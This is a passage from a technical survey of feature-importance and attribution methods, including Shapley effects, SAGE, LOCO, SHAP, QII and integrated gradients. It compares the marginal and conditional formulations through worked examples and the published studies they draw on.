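There is now an interaction piece, even though the function only adds its inputs. The variances of the pieces are 6.25, 4 and 1.75, which add up to 12, while Y has a variance of 7. The Sobol indices also reverse their usual order, as X₁ has a first-order index of 6.25 but a total index of only 3. These are the gains from adding X₁ to the regression first and last. Interactions make the last gain larger than the first, while correlation can make it smaller, and a real model may mix the two effects. Song and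 colleagues found in experiments that even both indices together can misrepresent how sensitive an output is to dependent inputs.

One repair only requires each piece to be uncorrelated with the pieces for smaller subsets of its features. Owen and Prieur raise two objections to the importance measures built on this decomposition. First, the decomposition requires that no combination of values be too rare compared with how often it would occur under independence, which rules out correlated normal variables. Second, the measures can be negative, so a feature that the function doesn't depend on, with an importance of 0, could rank above one that it does depend on.

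Shapley effects avoid both problems. The variance explained by a set of features exists for any distribution, as long as the output has finite variance, and it never falls when we add a feature. Owen and Prieur illustrate this with the weight of sea turtles, which depends on whether a turtle is male and whether it is carrying eggs, though no turtle is both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the turtles are males of 80 kg, a quarter are females of 100 kg without eggs, and a quarter are females of 120 kg with eggs. The variance is 275. Sex alone explains 225 of it and eggs alone explain 208, so sex gets 53% and eggs get 47%, and we can calculate these shares without a weight for egg-bearing males.

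For a linear function of jointly normal variables, the Shapley effects equal the LMG shares, because the expected value of one variable given others is a linear function of them. The best prediction of Y from any subset is then a linear regression, and v(S) is the variance that regression explains. Without normality, the Shapley effects and LMG shares can differ, even for a linear function. For example, let X₂ be standard normal, let X₁ = X₂², and let Y = X₁. X₁ and X₂ are uncorrelated, so LMG assigns all the variance to X₁. But X₂ also determines Y completely, so each variable has a Shapley effect of half the variance.

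Owen and Prieur welcome such results. Two features that determine each other always get equal Shapley effects, and replacing a feature by its logarithm, or by any other reversible transformation, changes nothing. The same property means that a feature can get credit without appearing in the function. If Y = X₁, and X₁ and X₂ are normal with correlation ρ, X₂ gets a fraction ρ²/2 of the variance. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) calls this credit for proxies undesirable. The same dispute over the exclusion criterion arises for linear models, and moving to general functions has not settled it.

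Shapley effects are hard to estimate because v(S) depends on the distribution of the missing features given the others. Song and colleagues proposed a Monte Carlo algorithm that needs draws from these conditional distributions. If the analyst has only a data set, Bachoc suggests in *Shapley effects* using the nearest neighbours of each case instead. For slow simulations, *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs* (2018) uses kriging, which replaces the simulator with a faster statistical approximation.

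### Dividing a model's accuracy

The variance of a model's output doesn't measure how accurate the model is. Suppose that the outcome is Y = X₁ but a badly trained model predicts X₁ + X₂, where X₂ is noise independent of X₁ and both have variance 1. The two features contribute equally to the variance of the predictions, although X₁ makes the predictions more accurate and X₂ makes them less accurate.

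Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, therefore divide accuracy. Their method, SAGE, takes the conditional expectation f_S(x_S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S] as the prediction from the features in S, and defines a coalition's worth as the resulting reduction in average loss:

v(S) = E[loss(E[f(X)], Y)] − E[loss(f_S(X_S), Y)].

With squared error, the bad model has v(1) = 1, v(2) = −1 and v(12) = 0. The SAGE values are 1 for X₁ and −1 for X₂, so the harmful feature gets a negative value. If the model is the best possible one, no value is negative. Its SAGE values under squared error are then its Shapley effects, and under the logarithmic loss usual in classification, v(S) is the mutual information between X_S and Y, which measures how much the features in S reduce our uncertainty about Y.

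SAGE values also equal the average of local Shapley values computed on the loss for each case. Covert and colleagues sample the global scores directly, which in their tests took 100 to 10,000 times fewer model evaluations than averaging local scores. Their algorithm uses the marginal expectation instead of the conditional one to keep the sampling simple, which makes the scores reflect the model's mechanism more and the information in the features less. They consider this approximation undesirable because it breaks the dependence between features and can produce combinations of values that never occur in real data.

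To test SAGE, they trained models on several thousand subsets of features for each of five data sets. They then measured the correlation between a model's performance and the total score of the features it used. A simple permutation test, which shuffles one column at a time and records the loss of accuracy, did almost as well as SAGE:

| Data set | SAGE | Permutation test | Retraining without one feature |
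|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 0.994 | 0.992 | 0.978 |
| Bike rentals | 0.982 | 0.980 | 0.965 |
| Credit quality | 0.957 | 0.957 | 0.262 |
| Breast cancer subtypes | 0.861 | 0.858 | −0.037 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.487 | 0.486 | −0.454 |

The large failures are all in the last column. Removing one pixel from an image of a digit hardly affects a retrained model, so the scores are mostly noise. The experiment is a good reason to consider features in combination, but only a slight reason to prefer SAGE to shuffling. SAGE was more clearly useful for finding faults. When Covert and colleagues shifted the month by one in a test set of the bank data, the model's accuracy fell and the month's score fell far below its usual level.

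Sarpong and Commey warn against using such scores to choose which features to keep, citing counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen. For a simple case, let Y = 2X₁ + X₃, where X₁ and X₃ are independent with variance 1, and let X₂ be a copy of X₁. X₁ and X₂ split the 4 units of variance that either could explain and get 2 each, while X₃ gets 1. The two features with the highest scores, X₁ and X₂, together explain only 4 units, whereas X₁ and X₃ together explain all 5.

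### Importance in the population

SAGE values describe one trained model. A hospital deciding which measurements to collect may care more about how accurate predictions from those measurements could be. *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (Williamson and Feng, 2020) defines v(S) as the accuracy of the best possible predictor that uses only the features in S. Accuracy can mean R², the share of correct classifications or the AUC (the probability that the predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one). The resulting Shapley values describe the population, so they don't depend on which learning algorithm the analyst uses.

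They have to be estimated, and with p features there are 2ᵖ predictors to train. Williamson and Feng train only a random sample of them. Their estimate has two sources of error, the limited number n of observations and the limited number of subsets. More computing can't remove the error from the observations, so there is little point in making the error from the subsets much smaller. Williamson and Feng prove that sampling a number of subsets proportional to n is enough, and that the estimates are then approximately normal in large samples, which gives confidence intervals. They sample very small and very large subsets more often, and many of these come up repeatedly, so there are fewer models to train than sampled subsets.

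In a simulation with 200 features, only three of which affected the outcome, the coverage of their 95% intervals approached 95% as the sample size grew from 500 to 4,000. A feature with no effect of its own but a correlation of 0.7 with one of the three had a true importance of 0.04, compared with 0.19 for the feature it was correlated with.

Williamson and Feng also predicted deaths in intensive care from 4,000 patient records with 37 features. Their method needed only 119 distinct subsets and took two hours. They ran it once with boosted trees and once with neural networks, and compared the two rankings by Kendall's τ. The agreement was 0.71 for their measure and 0.37 for the mean absolute SHAP value, a popular global score that averages the size of the local scores. They conclude that SHAP is a poor proxy for importance in the population. This seems right, but the low agreement does not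 count against SHAP as a description of models, since trees and networks may use different features. Much of the ranking also remained uncertain even with the better-suited measure, because the confidence intervals were quite wide.

### Leaving one feature out

A much cheaper measure compares two predictors, one trained on all the features and one on all but Xⱼ. LOCO, short for "leave out covariates", is the increase in expected squared error:

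LOCO(j) = E[(Y − μ₋ⱼ(X))²] − E[(Y − μ(X))²],

where μ is the best prediction from all the features and μ₋ⱼ is the best prediction without Xⱼ. This generalises Darlington's "usefulness" from linear regression to any function, and it equals the total Sobol index of μ. The Shapley value with the same measure of accuracy is a weighted average of LOCO scores, one for every submodel that the feature could join.

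Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, argue that this averaging adds little. A LOCO score of 7 means that the squared error rises by 7 if we drop the feature, but they find no comparable meaning for a Shapley value of 7. They also doubt that the game-theoretic axioms suit regression. Most submodels predict badly, so it's unclear why importance should depend on them, and when features interact, there is little reason to expect their importances to add up. *Axiomatic arguments for decomposing goodness of fit*, by Huettner and Sunder, recommends the Shapley value because it satisfies these axioms.

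Their main complaint is about correlation. LOCO gives a score of 0 to any feature that has an exact copy in the data, even if the outcome depends strongly on it. Williamson and Feng write that Shapley values "clearly address the issue of correlated features", because two copies share the credit instead of both getting 0. Verdinelli and Wasserman reply that sharing the credit does not remove the effect of correlation. They compare four cases of a linear model, shown here with ten features of variance 1. Each cell gives the importance of X₁.

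| Coefficient of X₁ | Coefficients of the other nine | Features | LOCO | Shapley | Decorrelated LOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | independent | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 0 | all identical | 0 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 0 | 1 | independent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | all identical | 0 | 8.1 | 0 |

In the second row, the Shapley value makes the only feature in the equation look unimportant, because it divides most of that feature's credit among nine copies. In the last row, it gives a tenth of the explained variance of 81 to a feature that is not in the equation. With more features, these two scores would be further from the squared coefficients.

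Decorrelated LOCO is one of their alternatives. It is the score that LOCO would have if Xⱼ kept its own distribution but were independent of the other features, divided by the variance of Xⱼ. It satisfies three axioms that they propose in place of Shapley's:

- A feature's importance is 0 if and only if μ does not depend on it.
- Importance does not depend on the correlation between the feature and the others.
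- In a linear model, importance is the squared coefficient.

Verdinelli and Wasserman call this correction a "Faustian bargain". Making the features independent means predicting for combinations that hardly occur in the data, where a fitted model can be badly wrong. In one simulation, Y was 5W plus noise and another feature was close to 3W². Decorrelated LOCO came out far too small, because the data contained no cases with a large W and a small value of the other feature. With exact copies, no one can tell from the data which copy Y depends on, so the 9 in the second row exists in theory but can't be estimated.

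They therefore recommend a compromise, dividing LOCO by the part of the feature's variance that the other features cannot predict. For Y = 2X₁ + X₂ with a correlation of 0.5, LOCO is 3 for X₁ and 0.75 for X₂. Each feature leaves 0.75 of the other's variance unexplained, so the normalised scores are 4 and 1, the squared coefficients. Some of the distortion remains in nonlinear models. If Y = X₁² and the features are normal, the normalised score of X₁ rises from 2 without correlation to 3.62 when X₁ has a correlation of 0.9 with another feature.

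Whether correlation is a distortion depends on the purpose. Someone deciding whether to pay for a measurement should want a score of 0 for an exact copy, because dropping the copy does not make predictions worse. Verdinelli and Wasserman concede that the third axiom is also open to question. A squared coefficient depends on the feature's units and leaves out the mixed term. Their argument does show that Shapley values will not recover a feature's own effect from correlated data. For users who want that effect, they also suggest computing LOCO for a whole group of correlated features and watching how the score changes as the group grows.

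### Confidence intervals near zero

Statistical inference is hardest for features whose importance is at or near 0. LOCO and the Shapley values based on it are averages of squared differences, so 0 is their smallest possible value. The estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n when the true value is clearly positive, but in proportion to 1/n when it is 0, where the usual normal approximation fails. Verdinelli and Wasserman know of no confidence interval that has the right coverage everywhere and the right length in both cases.

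The remedies all give up some precision. To test whether a feature's importance is 0, Williamson and Feng use separate parts of the data to estimate the accuracy of a predictor that uses no features and the sum of that accuracy and the feature's importance. Neither quantity is 0 for a measure such as the AUC, so the difference between the two estimates is approximately normally distributed. Verdinelli and Wasserman widen the confidence interval at both ends by the standard deviation of Y divided by √n.

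The choice of learning algorithm can cause a larger error than any of this. When Verdinelli and Wasserman applied standard random forests to a linear model with 21 features, the estimated importance of one feature fell further below its true value as the correlations grew, so an interval around that estimate would have been centred on the wrong value. Fitting a linear regression first, and then a forest to its residuals, largely solved the problem in their example.

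Recent work on inference tends to favour measures that need fewer models. *Disentangled Feature Importance*, a 2025 paper, focuses on LOCO and on CPI, which permutes a feature conditionally on the others. It uses Shapley values only as a simulation benchmark, citing the need for tractable computation and valid measures of uncertainty.

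## The view that scores should describe the model alone

A trained model is a fixed rule for turning inputs into an output. On one view, a local score should describe only this rule. A feature that the rule does not use should then get a score of 0, even if it is strongly correlated with features that the rule does use. For Shapley methods, this means filling in the absent features with values that do not depend on the values of the present ones.

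The case for this view is easiest to see in an audit. In *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, Datta, Sen and Zick describe a moving company that uses an automated system to help decide whom to hire. The system receives each applicant's gender and ability to lift heavy weights, which are correlated with each other and with the hiring decisions. Whether the system relies on gender or on lifting ability matters in law, because the company may be able to defend using lifting ability as a business necessity.

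An experiment can show which of the two inputs the system uses, but correlations cannot. In the example, the system approves 20% of the women. An analyst replaces every woman's entry for gender with a random value, and the number of approved women stays the same. When the analyst randomizes lifting ability instead, women's hiring rises by 20%. The system therefore relies on lifting ability and not on gender. A score that gave gender part of the credit because of the correlation would wrongly suggest that the system uses gender.

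### From masked inputs to SHAP

Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, were among the first to explain single predictions with Shapley values. Earlier general methods masked one feature at a time and recorded how much the prediction changed. This fails when features can replace each other. For example, "1 OR 1" stays true if we mask either value, so masking them one at a time gives both a score of zero.

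Štrumbelj and Kononenko therefore looked at every subset of features. In a 2009 paper with a co-author, they had retrained the classifier on each subset. In 2010 they used a single trained classifier and averaged its output over all possible values of the absent features, weighting each combination equally. If both values in the OR expression are unknown, three of the four combinations make it true, so the expected output is 3/4. Knowing either value, or both, raises it to 1. The increase of 1/4 is the same for all three coalitions, so each value gets a score of 1/8.

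The equal weights remove any link between present and absent features, because the average does not use the data. Štrumbelj and Kononenko chose them to avoid assuming that some values matter more than others. But the weights affect the scores. If each feature were independently 1 in 90% of cases, the expected output would be 0.99 before we knew any of the values, and each score would be only 0.005.

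Quantitative Input Influence, or QII, instead draws replacement values from each feature's own distribution. Its basic form is

influence of i = Q(X) − Q(X with feature i replaced by an independent random draw),

where Q is whatever the analyst wants to explain. Q can be the probability that the system approves one particular applicant, the approval rate among women, or the gap in approval rates between women and everyone else. The last choice helps an auditor find out which proxy for gender produces the gap. If Q is the probability of the decision that a person actually received, the influence is the probability that replacing the feature would change that decision.

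An input may have little influence alone but a lot in combination with others. Datta and colleagues therefore also replace whole sets of inputs and average the influence an input adds to different sets. The Shapley value is one of the averages they consider.

Sundararajan and Najmi show that QII's scores can differ from those of the marginal version because QII draws each replacement value separately. Suppose the model multiplies two bits that are always equal, and each is 1 with probability 1/2. The average output is 1/2 if we draw the bits together and 1/4 if we draw them separately. The scores for the input (1, 1), whose output is 1, therefore add up to 1/2 in the marginal version and 3/4 in QII.

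SHAP brought these methods together. Lundberg and Lee (2016), in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, had already proposed a common additive form for several of them. A year later, Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, wrote this form as

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ,

where zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. They showed that six existing methods fit it. Besides QII and two other Shapley methods, these include LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one input, and DeepLIFT, which compares a neural network's output with its output for a reference input. Lundberg and Lee then required three properties:

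- Local accuracy: φ₀ and the scores of the present features add up to the prediction.
- Missingness: a feature that is missing from the input gets a score of 0.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much to every coalition as before, its score does not fall.

They concluded that only the Shapley value has all three properties. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that this claim is mistaken because it omits symmetry. For example, a model might multiply three features that are all 1 in the case at hand but almost always 0 in the population. A rule that adds the features in one fixed order and credits each with whatever it adds has all three properties, but it gives nearly all the credit to the last feature. The Shapley value gives each feature about a third.

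Restoring the symmetry axiom repairs the theorem but leaves a larger gap. The theorem determines how to divide the worth of the full coalition once we have a value function, and it does not tell us which value function to use. Lundberg and Lee chose the conditional expectation because most models cannot process inputs with missing values. Since it is hard to compute, they offered two simplifications:

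E[f(X) | X_S = x_S] ≈ E[f(x_S, X_A)] ≈ f(x_S, E[X_A]).

The first, which gives the marginal version, assumes that the features are independent, and the second also assumes that the model is linear. In *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, Rozenfeld (2024) attributes SHAP's popularity to its basis in game theory, a fast algorithm that works for any model (KernelSHAP), and well-maintained open-source software.

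### Intervening on the inputs of a program

Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal simplification was right and the conditional definition was wrong. Their premise is that the scores should explain why the program's output for this input differs from its average output. This question concerns only causes inside the computer, where the program's inputs cause its output regardless of the causal relations in the outside world.

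This is why they distinguish between an object's true features and the program's inputs. Normally the two are equal. In the bike-rental example, the operator types in the actual season and the temperature outside. But the operator could type in "summer" on a winter day. This would change the program's season input without changing the actual season or temperature, and the program would still receive the actual temperature.

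In a causal diagram, each true feature has an arrow to the matching input, and all the inputs have arrows to the output. Setting some inputs by hand cuts the arrows from their true features. The other inputs still copy theirs, so they keep their usual joint distribution. If we set the first of three inputs to x₁, the expected output is

E[output | do(X₁ = x₁)] = Σ f(x₁, x₂, x₃) P(x₂, x₃),

where the sum runs over the values of the other two inputs. This is the marginal expectation. The conditional expectation has P(x₂, x₃ | x₁) in place of P(x₂, x₃), so it also includes what x₁ tells us about the other features.

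In the first section's kidney-stone example, the analyst had to know that stone size was a confounder before adjusting for it. Here the analyst does not need to identify confounders, because any hidden common causes that may connect the true features can affect the output only through the program's inputs, and the analyst knows all of those.

Janzing and colleagues illustrate the difference with the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, where the two features are fair bits that are always equal. For the input (1, 1), the two versions give:

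| Version | v(neither) | v(x₁) | v(x₂) | v(both) | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Marginal | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

The conditional version gives half of the credit to x₂, a feature that the function f does not use. This is consistent with the dummy axiom, which applies to the value function v and not to f. x₂ is not a dummy in the conditional game, because knowing that x₂ is 1 raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1. A feature that f ignores is always a dummy in the marginal game.

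The conditional version also has trouble with additivity. Sundararajan and Najmi consider a feature x that is almost always 1 and a feature y that is almost always 1 or 2, equally often. In one very rare case, both are 5. In that case, explaining the function x using x alone gives x a score of 5 − 1 = 4, and explaining y² using y alone gives y a score of 25 − 2.5 = 22.5. For the sum x + y², the conditional version gives each feature 13.25, half of the total of 26.5, instead of the 4 and 22.5 we might expect, because either feature alone is enough to identify the rare case. This matters for models that average many decision trees, since each tree may use only some of the features. On a data set of diabetes patients, Sundararajan and Najmi found large discrepancies with as few as two small trees.

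Sundararajan and Najmi also trained a linear model on the same data from 442 patients, with ten features each. The model used only three of the features, but the conditional version gave non-zero scores to the other seven too. They computed the conditional expectations directly from the patients who shared the known values. If no other patient has the same blood pressure, then blood pressure alone identifies the patient, and the conditional expectation is already the full prediction. When this is true of every feature, all ten get the same score. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data is enough to cause this. Treating nearby values as equal helps, but the scores then depend on how close two values must be to count as equal. This is a serious problem for anyone who computes conditional scores from raw data, but better estimates of the conditional expectation could reduce it. The two-bit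 example raises a more fundamental objection because it involves no estimation.

Rozenfeld also analyzes that example causally. Suppose that one bit causes the other, and that we always add the cause before the effect. Whichever bit is the cause then gets the whole 1/2, and the other gets 0. The conditional score of 1/4 each is the average of the two possible cases. Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional version treats correlation as causation in both directions at once, and he calls it fundamentally flawed. He regards the main drawback of the marginal version, running the model on combinations of values that may never occur, as a practical problem.

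The algebra is right, but the conclusion depends on reading the scores as causal. Grömping defended the same kind of averaging in linear regression as a precaution when the causal order is unknown. Someone who only wants to know what each feature reveals about the prediction makes no causal claim. Janzing and colleagues' argument is stronger because it starts from a clear question about the program. For that question, the marginal expectation is the correct answer.

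Some questions need a different score. *On Shapley Credit Allocation for Interpretability* (Basu, 2020) accepts the marginal version for explaining why a model predicted cancer, but not for explaining what caused it to do so. If a model uses smoking and not genes, the marginal version gives genes a score of 0, even if they contributed to the prediction by making the person more likely to smoke.

The marginal version also does not show whether an input that affects the model's prediction affects the real outcome. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, use the familiar example of ice cream and drowning. If we raise ice cream sales in a model that uses them to predict drownings, the prediction rises, but ice cream sales do not cause drownings. They prove that changing a model's input has a non-zero average effect on the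 prediction if and only if the feature is a direct cause of the outcome, but only under demanding conditions. The data must include all the relevant variables, none of the features may be an effect of the outcome, the model must reproduce the conditional probabilities exactly, and the dependencies in the data must match the causal diagram. If some causes are unobserved, features that are not causes can also affect the prediction.

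### Linear functions

For a linear function, the marginal score has a simple formula. Let

f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ.

The marginal expectation keeps the values of the present features and replaces the absent ones with their means:

v(S) = β₀ + Σ βⱼxⱼ + Σ βⱼE[Xⱼ],

where the first sum runs over the present features and the second over the absent ones. When feature i joins a coalition, the term βᵢE[Xᵢ] becomes βᵢxᵢ and nothing else changes. The feature therefore adds the same amount in every order, and its score is

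φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]).

Lundberg and Lee derive this formula assuming that the features are independent, and credit Štrumbelj and Kononenko with noting it earlier. The derivation above for the marginal version does not require this assumption.

Correlation does affect the conditional scores. For two jointly normal features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, the conditional score of the first feature is

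β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂),

as Rozenfeld shows. Take the familiar coefficients 2 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5, and an input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2. Both marginal scores are 2. The conditional scores are 1.25 and 2.75. If we change the second coefficient to 0, the marginal scores are 2 and 0, while the conditional scores are 1 and 1.

The marginal version therefore satisfies a local form of the exclusion criterion from linear regression, but it does not solve the problem of dividing the explained variance. If we square the marginal scores and average them over the population, each feature gets βᵢ² times its variance. With coefficients 2 and 1, these averages are 4 and 1. They add up to 5, although the model explains a variance of 7, because they leave out the mixed term of 2.

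Janzing and colleagues tested the two versions numerically on linear functions. They took βᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]) as the true contribution of each feature and measured how far the scores were from it. They computed the marginal scores with the SHAP software and the conditional scores with SHAPR, a package based on work by Aas, Jullum and Løland.

In the first experiment, they simulated normally distributed data with three features. One feature had a coefficient of 0, and they chose the other coefficients, the correlations and the input at random. They did this 1,000 times, then repeated the experiment with ten features, three of them with a coefficient of 0. The second experiment used real measurements from smartphone sensors, with 10,299 samples and 561 features. In each of 1,000 runs, they picked four features at random and trained a linear model to predict one of them from the other three. The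 features were related because they all depended on what the person carrying the phone was doing.

They plotted the errors as histograms and concluded that the marginal version was better. In the simulations, its most precise scores came mainly from the features with a coefficient of 0. But the experiments were almost certain to favor the marginal version, because the formula used as the truth is the exact marginal score. The marginal version's only errors came from estimating that score with a limited sample, while the conditional scores follow a different definition and would have missed the target even with unlimited data. The experiments show that the two versions can differ on realistic data, but the case for the marginal version still rests on the causal argument.

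### Baseline Shapley values and integrated gradients

The baseline Shapley value breaks the link more directly, by switching features from their values in the reference input b to their values in x, one at a time and in every possible order. Sundararajan and Najmi recommend it because it avoids the failures they found in the conditional version. A feature the model ignores gets 0, and the score for a sum of two functions is the sum of their scores.

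Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, moves all the features at once. It follows the straight line from b to x and adds up the effect of each feature's small changes along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(b + t(x − b)) dt.

The point moves along the line from b to x as t runs from 0 to 1. The partial derivative measures how fast the output changes with feature i at each point.

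This method also extends the Shapley value. Suppose we split each feature's change from bᵢ to xᵢ into 1,000 small steps and treat every step as a separate player. When the steps arrive in random order, those of different features mix, so all the features change at about the same pace and stay close to the straight line. If the function is smooth, the sum of the Shapley values of a feature's steps approaches its integrated gradient as the steps get smaller. Economists call this construction the Aumann–Shapley method and use it to share costs.

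Both methods belong to a larger family. A path method picks a route from b to x and credits each change in the output to the feature that is moving. Integrated gradients uses the straight line. The baseline Shapley value averages over n! routes, one for each order of the features. Janzing and colleagues cite a theorem that any attribution method is a path method or a weighted average of path methods if it meets four conditions:

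- The scores add up to f(x) − f(b).
- A feature that f does not depend on gets 0.
- Two programs that compute the same function get the same scores.
- The scores for a weighted sum of functions are the same weighted sum of their scores.

Among methods that use a single path, only integrated gradients treats symmetric features alike. Some methods that average over several paths do too, including the baseline Shapley value. The usual axioms therefore do not determine the scores, even with symmetry added. The table shows how much integrated gradients and the baseline Shapley value can differ for x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 1, with a reference of 0 for both features.

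| Function | Output | Baseline Shapley | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| The smaller of x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 1 |
| (x₁ + x₂)³ | 216 | 170 and 46 | 180 and 36 |

On the straight line, x₂ is always the smaller of the two, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit in the first row. The baseline Shapley value splits the credit because the output stays at 0 until both features have changed. (Sundararajan and Najmi print 2.5 and −1.5 for this case, but their definition gives 0.5 and 0.5.)

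Sundararajan and Najmi need two further axioms to single out each method. The first, which is the same for both methods, is that scores must not depend on units, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit for temperature. If the second axiom is that raising a feature never lowers its score when the function never decreases in that feature, the baseline Shapley value is the only method left. Integrated gradients is the only one left if the second axiom is proportionality instead. This axiom applies when the function depends only on the sum of the features and the reference is 0, and it requires scores proportional to the features' values, such as 180 and 36 for values of 5 and 1. Sundararajan and Najmi obtain both results by translating attribution problems into cost-sharing problems, for which economists had already proved them.

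Neither condition seems compelling enough to settle the choice between the two methods, which in practice often depends on the type of model. Integrated gradients needs a function with derivatives, which rules out decision trees. It has an advantage for images because, with a black reference image, it evaluates the model on darker copies of the photograph, while the baseline Shapley value uses images that mix black pixels with pixels from the photograph.

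Words are a better fit for the baseline Shapley value, since there is no natural path from one word to another. *Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026) applies it to FinBERT, a language model that rates the tone of financial texts, and converts the model's output to a scale from −1 to 1. A sentence about a company reporting strong earnings for the quarter scores 0.94, and the reference, a neutral sentence about a financial statement for the year, scores −0.04. Of the 0.98 difference, "strong" gets 0.95, "earnings" 0.05, and the phrase about the quarter −0.02.

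### Choosing the reference

These scores explain a difference between two sentences, and a different reference sentence would change them. If it had "weak" where the original has "strong", the score of "strong" would measure the effect of replacing bad news with good news, rather than of adding good news to a neutral report.

The choice of reference can change a score greatly and even reverse its sign. For the bike-rental prediction on the 7-degree day, the temperature's score was −130 with a summer day as the reference and −50 with the yearly average. With a reference of 0 degrees, it would be +70.

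A feature also gets a score of 0 whenever its value equals the reference value, even if the model relies on it heavily. For example, if the reference is an all-black image, a black pixel always scores 0.

Sundararajan and Najmi see this as a way to adapt the explanation to its user. A rejected loan applicant can't get younger but may be able to finish high school. If the reference has the same age as the applicant, age gets a score of 0 and the whole difference goes to the other features. These scores can be useful advice, but a lender could choose the same reference to hide the role of age. The applicant therefore needs to know the reference as well as the scores.

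Sarpong and Commey list common reference inputs, including all zeros, the population mean, a blurred version of an image and a paraphrase of a sentence. They conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and ask researchers to report those assumptions along with the scores. An all-zero input is easy to specify, but it may not represent the absence of information. For example, zero degrees is a cold temperature, and a black image is still an image.

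### Symmetry and random references

The marginal version avoids choosing a single reference by averaging over the population, but the scores then depend on how common each value is. Sundararajan and Najmi object that this violates symmetry. In their example, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂, and the features are independent. Each is 1 or 2, and the probability of a 2 is p for the first and q for the second. For the input (2, 2), the first feature gets 1 − p and the second gets 1 − q. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, the scores are 0.1 and 0.9, although the function is symmetric in the features and both have the value 2. Since the features are independent, the conditional version gives the same scores.

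Janzing and colleagues reply that the scores should do this. The scores explain why the output differs from its average, and a feature contributes more to that difference when its value is far from its mean. A value of 2 is normal for the first feature and unusual for the second. If the first feature were at its mean, it would contribute nothing. They add that the Shapley value does not violate the symmetry axiom, because the value function is not symmetric. Knowing only the first feature gives an expected output of 2 + 1.1 = 3.1, and knowing only the second gives 2 + 1.9 = 3.9.

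The reply is convincing as long as the question is about the difference from the average, but it also means that marginal scores don't depend on the model alone. Suppose a second city, with an average temperature of 5 degrees, uses the same bike-rental model. On a 7-degree day, the model predicts 70 rentals in both cities. The temperature gets a score of −50 in the first city, where the day is unusually cold, and +20 in the second, where it is mild.

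## The view that scores should respect the data distribution

To compute marginal scores, an analyst has to run the model on combinations of values that may never occur. In an example from Rozenfeld, the features include age and possession of a driving licence, so some combinations describe children who hold a licence. Rozenfeld regards this as a practical drawback, but supporters of the conditional version consider it a more basic mistake. Developers train and test a model on real cases, and users apply it to real cases. Supporters therefore argue that its output for a ten-year-old with a licence is an accident of the learning algorithm and should not affect the explanation of a real person's score. The conditional version avoids such inputs because it averages only over cases that share the known values.

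Its supporters also argue that proxies carry information. If neighbourhood reveals race, a lender's model can treat applicants differently by race without having race as an input. Kumar and colleagues cite Adler and colleagues, who hold that we can estimate a feature's information content by trying to predict it from the other features. On this view, a score of 0 for race would hide this difference in treatment from someone investigating redlining.

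### Different formulas with the same predictions

Kumar and colleagues illustrate the problem of impossible inputs with an engineered feature. A data set contains two standard normal features, X₁ and X₂, and the analyst adds their product, X₃ = X₁X₂. To find the worth of the coalition {1, 2}, the marginal version keeps x₁ and x₂ and takes X₃ from other rows. The resulting inputs almost always violate x₃ = x₁x₂. The training data contain no such inputs, so the model's outputs for them depend on how it happens to extrapolate.

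Three functions that a learning algorithm might produce from these data show how much this matters. They have the same output for every real case. The table gives their scores for x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2 and x₃ = 2, where the output is 2, with X₁ and X₂ independent.

| Function | Marginal scores of x₁, x₂, x₃ | Conditional scores of x₁, x₂, x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| x₃ | 0, 0, 2 | 1/3, 1/3, 4/3 |
| x₁x₂ | 1, 1, 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 4/3 |
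| 101x₃ − 100x₁x₂ | −100, −100, 202 | 1/3, 1/3, 4/3 |

The conditional scores are the same in every row because they depend only on outputs for cases that can occur. The marginal scores vary widely from row to row, and we could not determine which row is right by testing on real data.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, generalise this point. If a few hidden variables generate all the features, then, apart from noise, the real cases satisfy certain equations and lie on a thin surface within the space of possible inputs. This surface is the data manifold. If one of the equations is written as g(x) = 0, adding a multiple of g to a model does not change its predictions on the manifold, but it can change the marginal scores.

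A supporter of the marginal version can answer that the three functions are different programs and should get different scores. The coefficient of 101 matters a great deal to someone who wants to know what will happen if an operator enters a wrong value for x₃. But most people who ask for an explanation want to know about a real case, and for them the difference is irrelevant.

### Extrapolation in permutation importance

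The permutation test has the same problem, because shuffling a column separates its values from the rest of their rows. If a model uses gender and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column creates pregnant men as often as pregnant women. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives this example and studies the consequences in a simulation with ten features.

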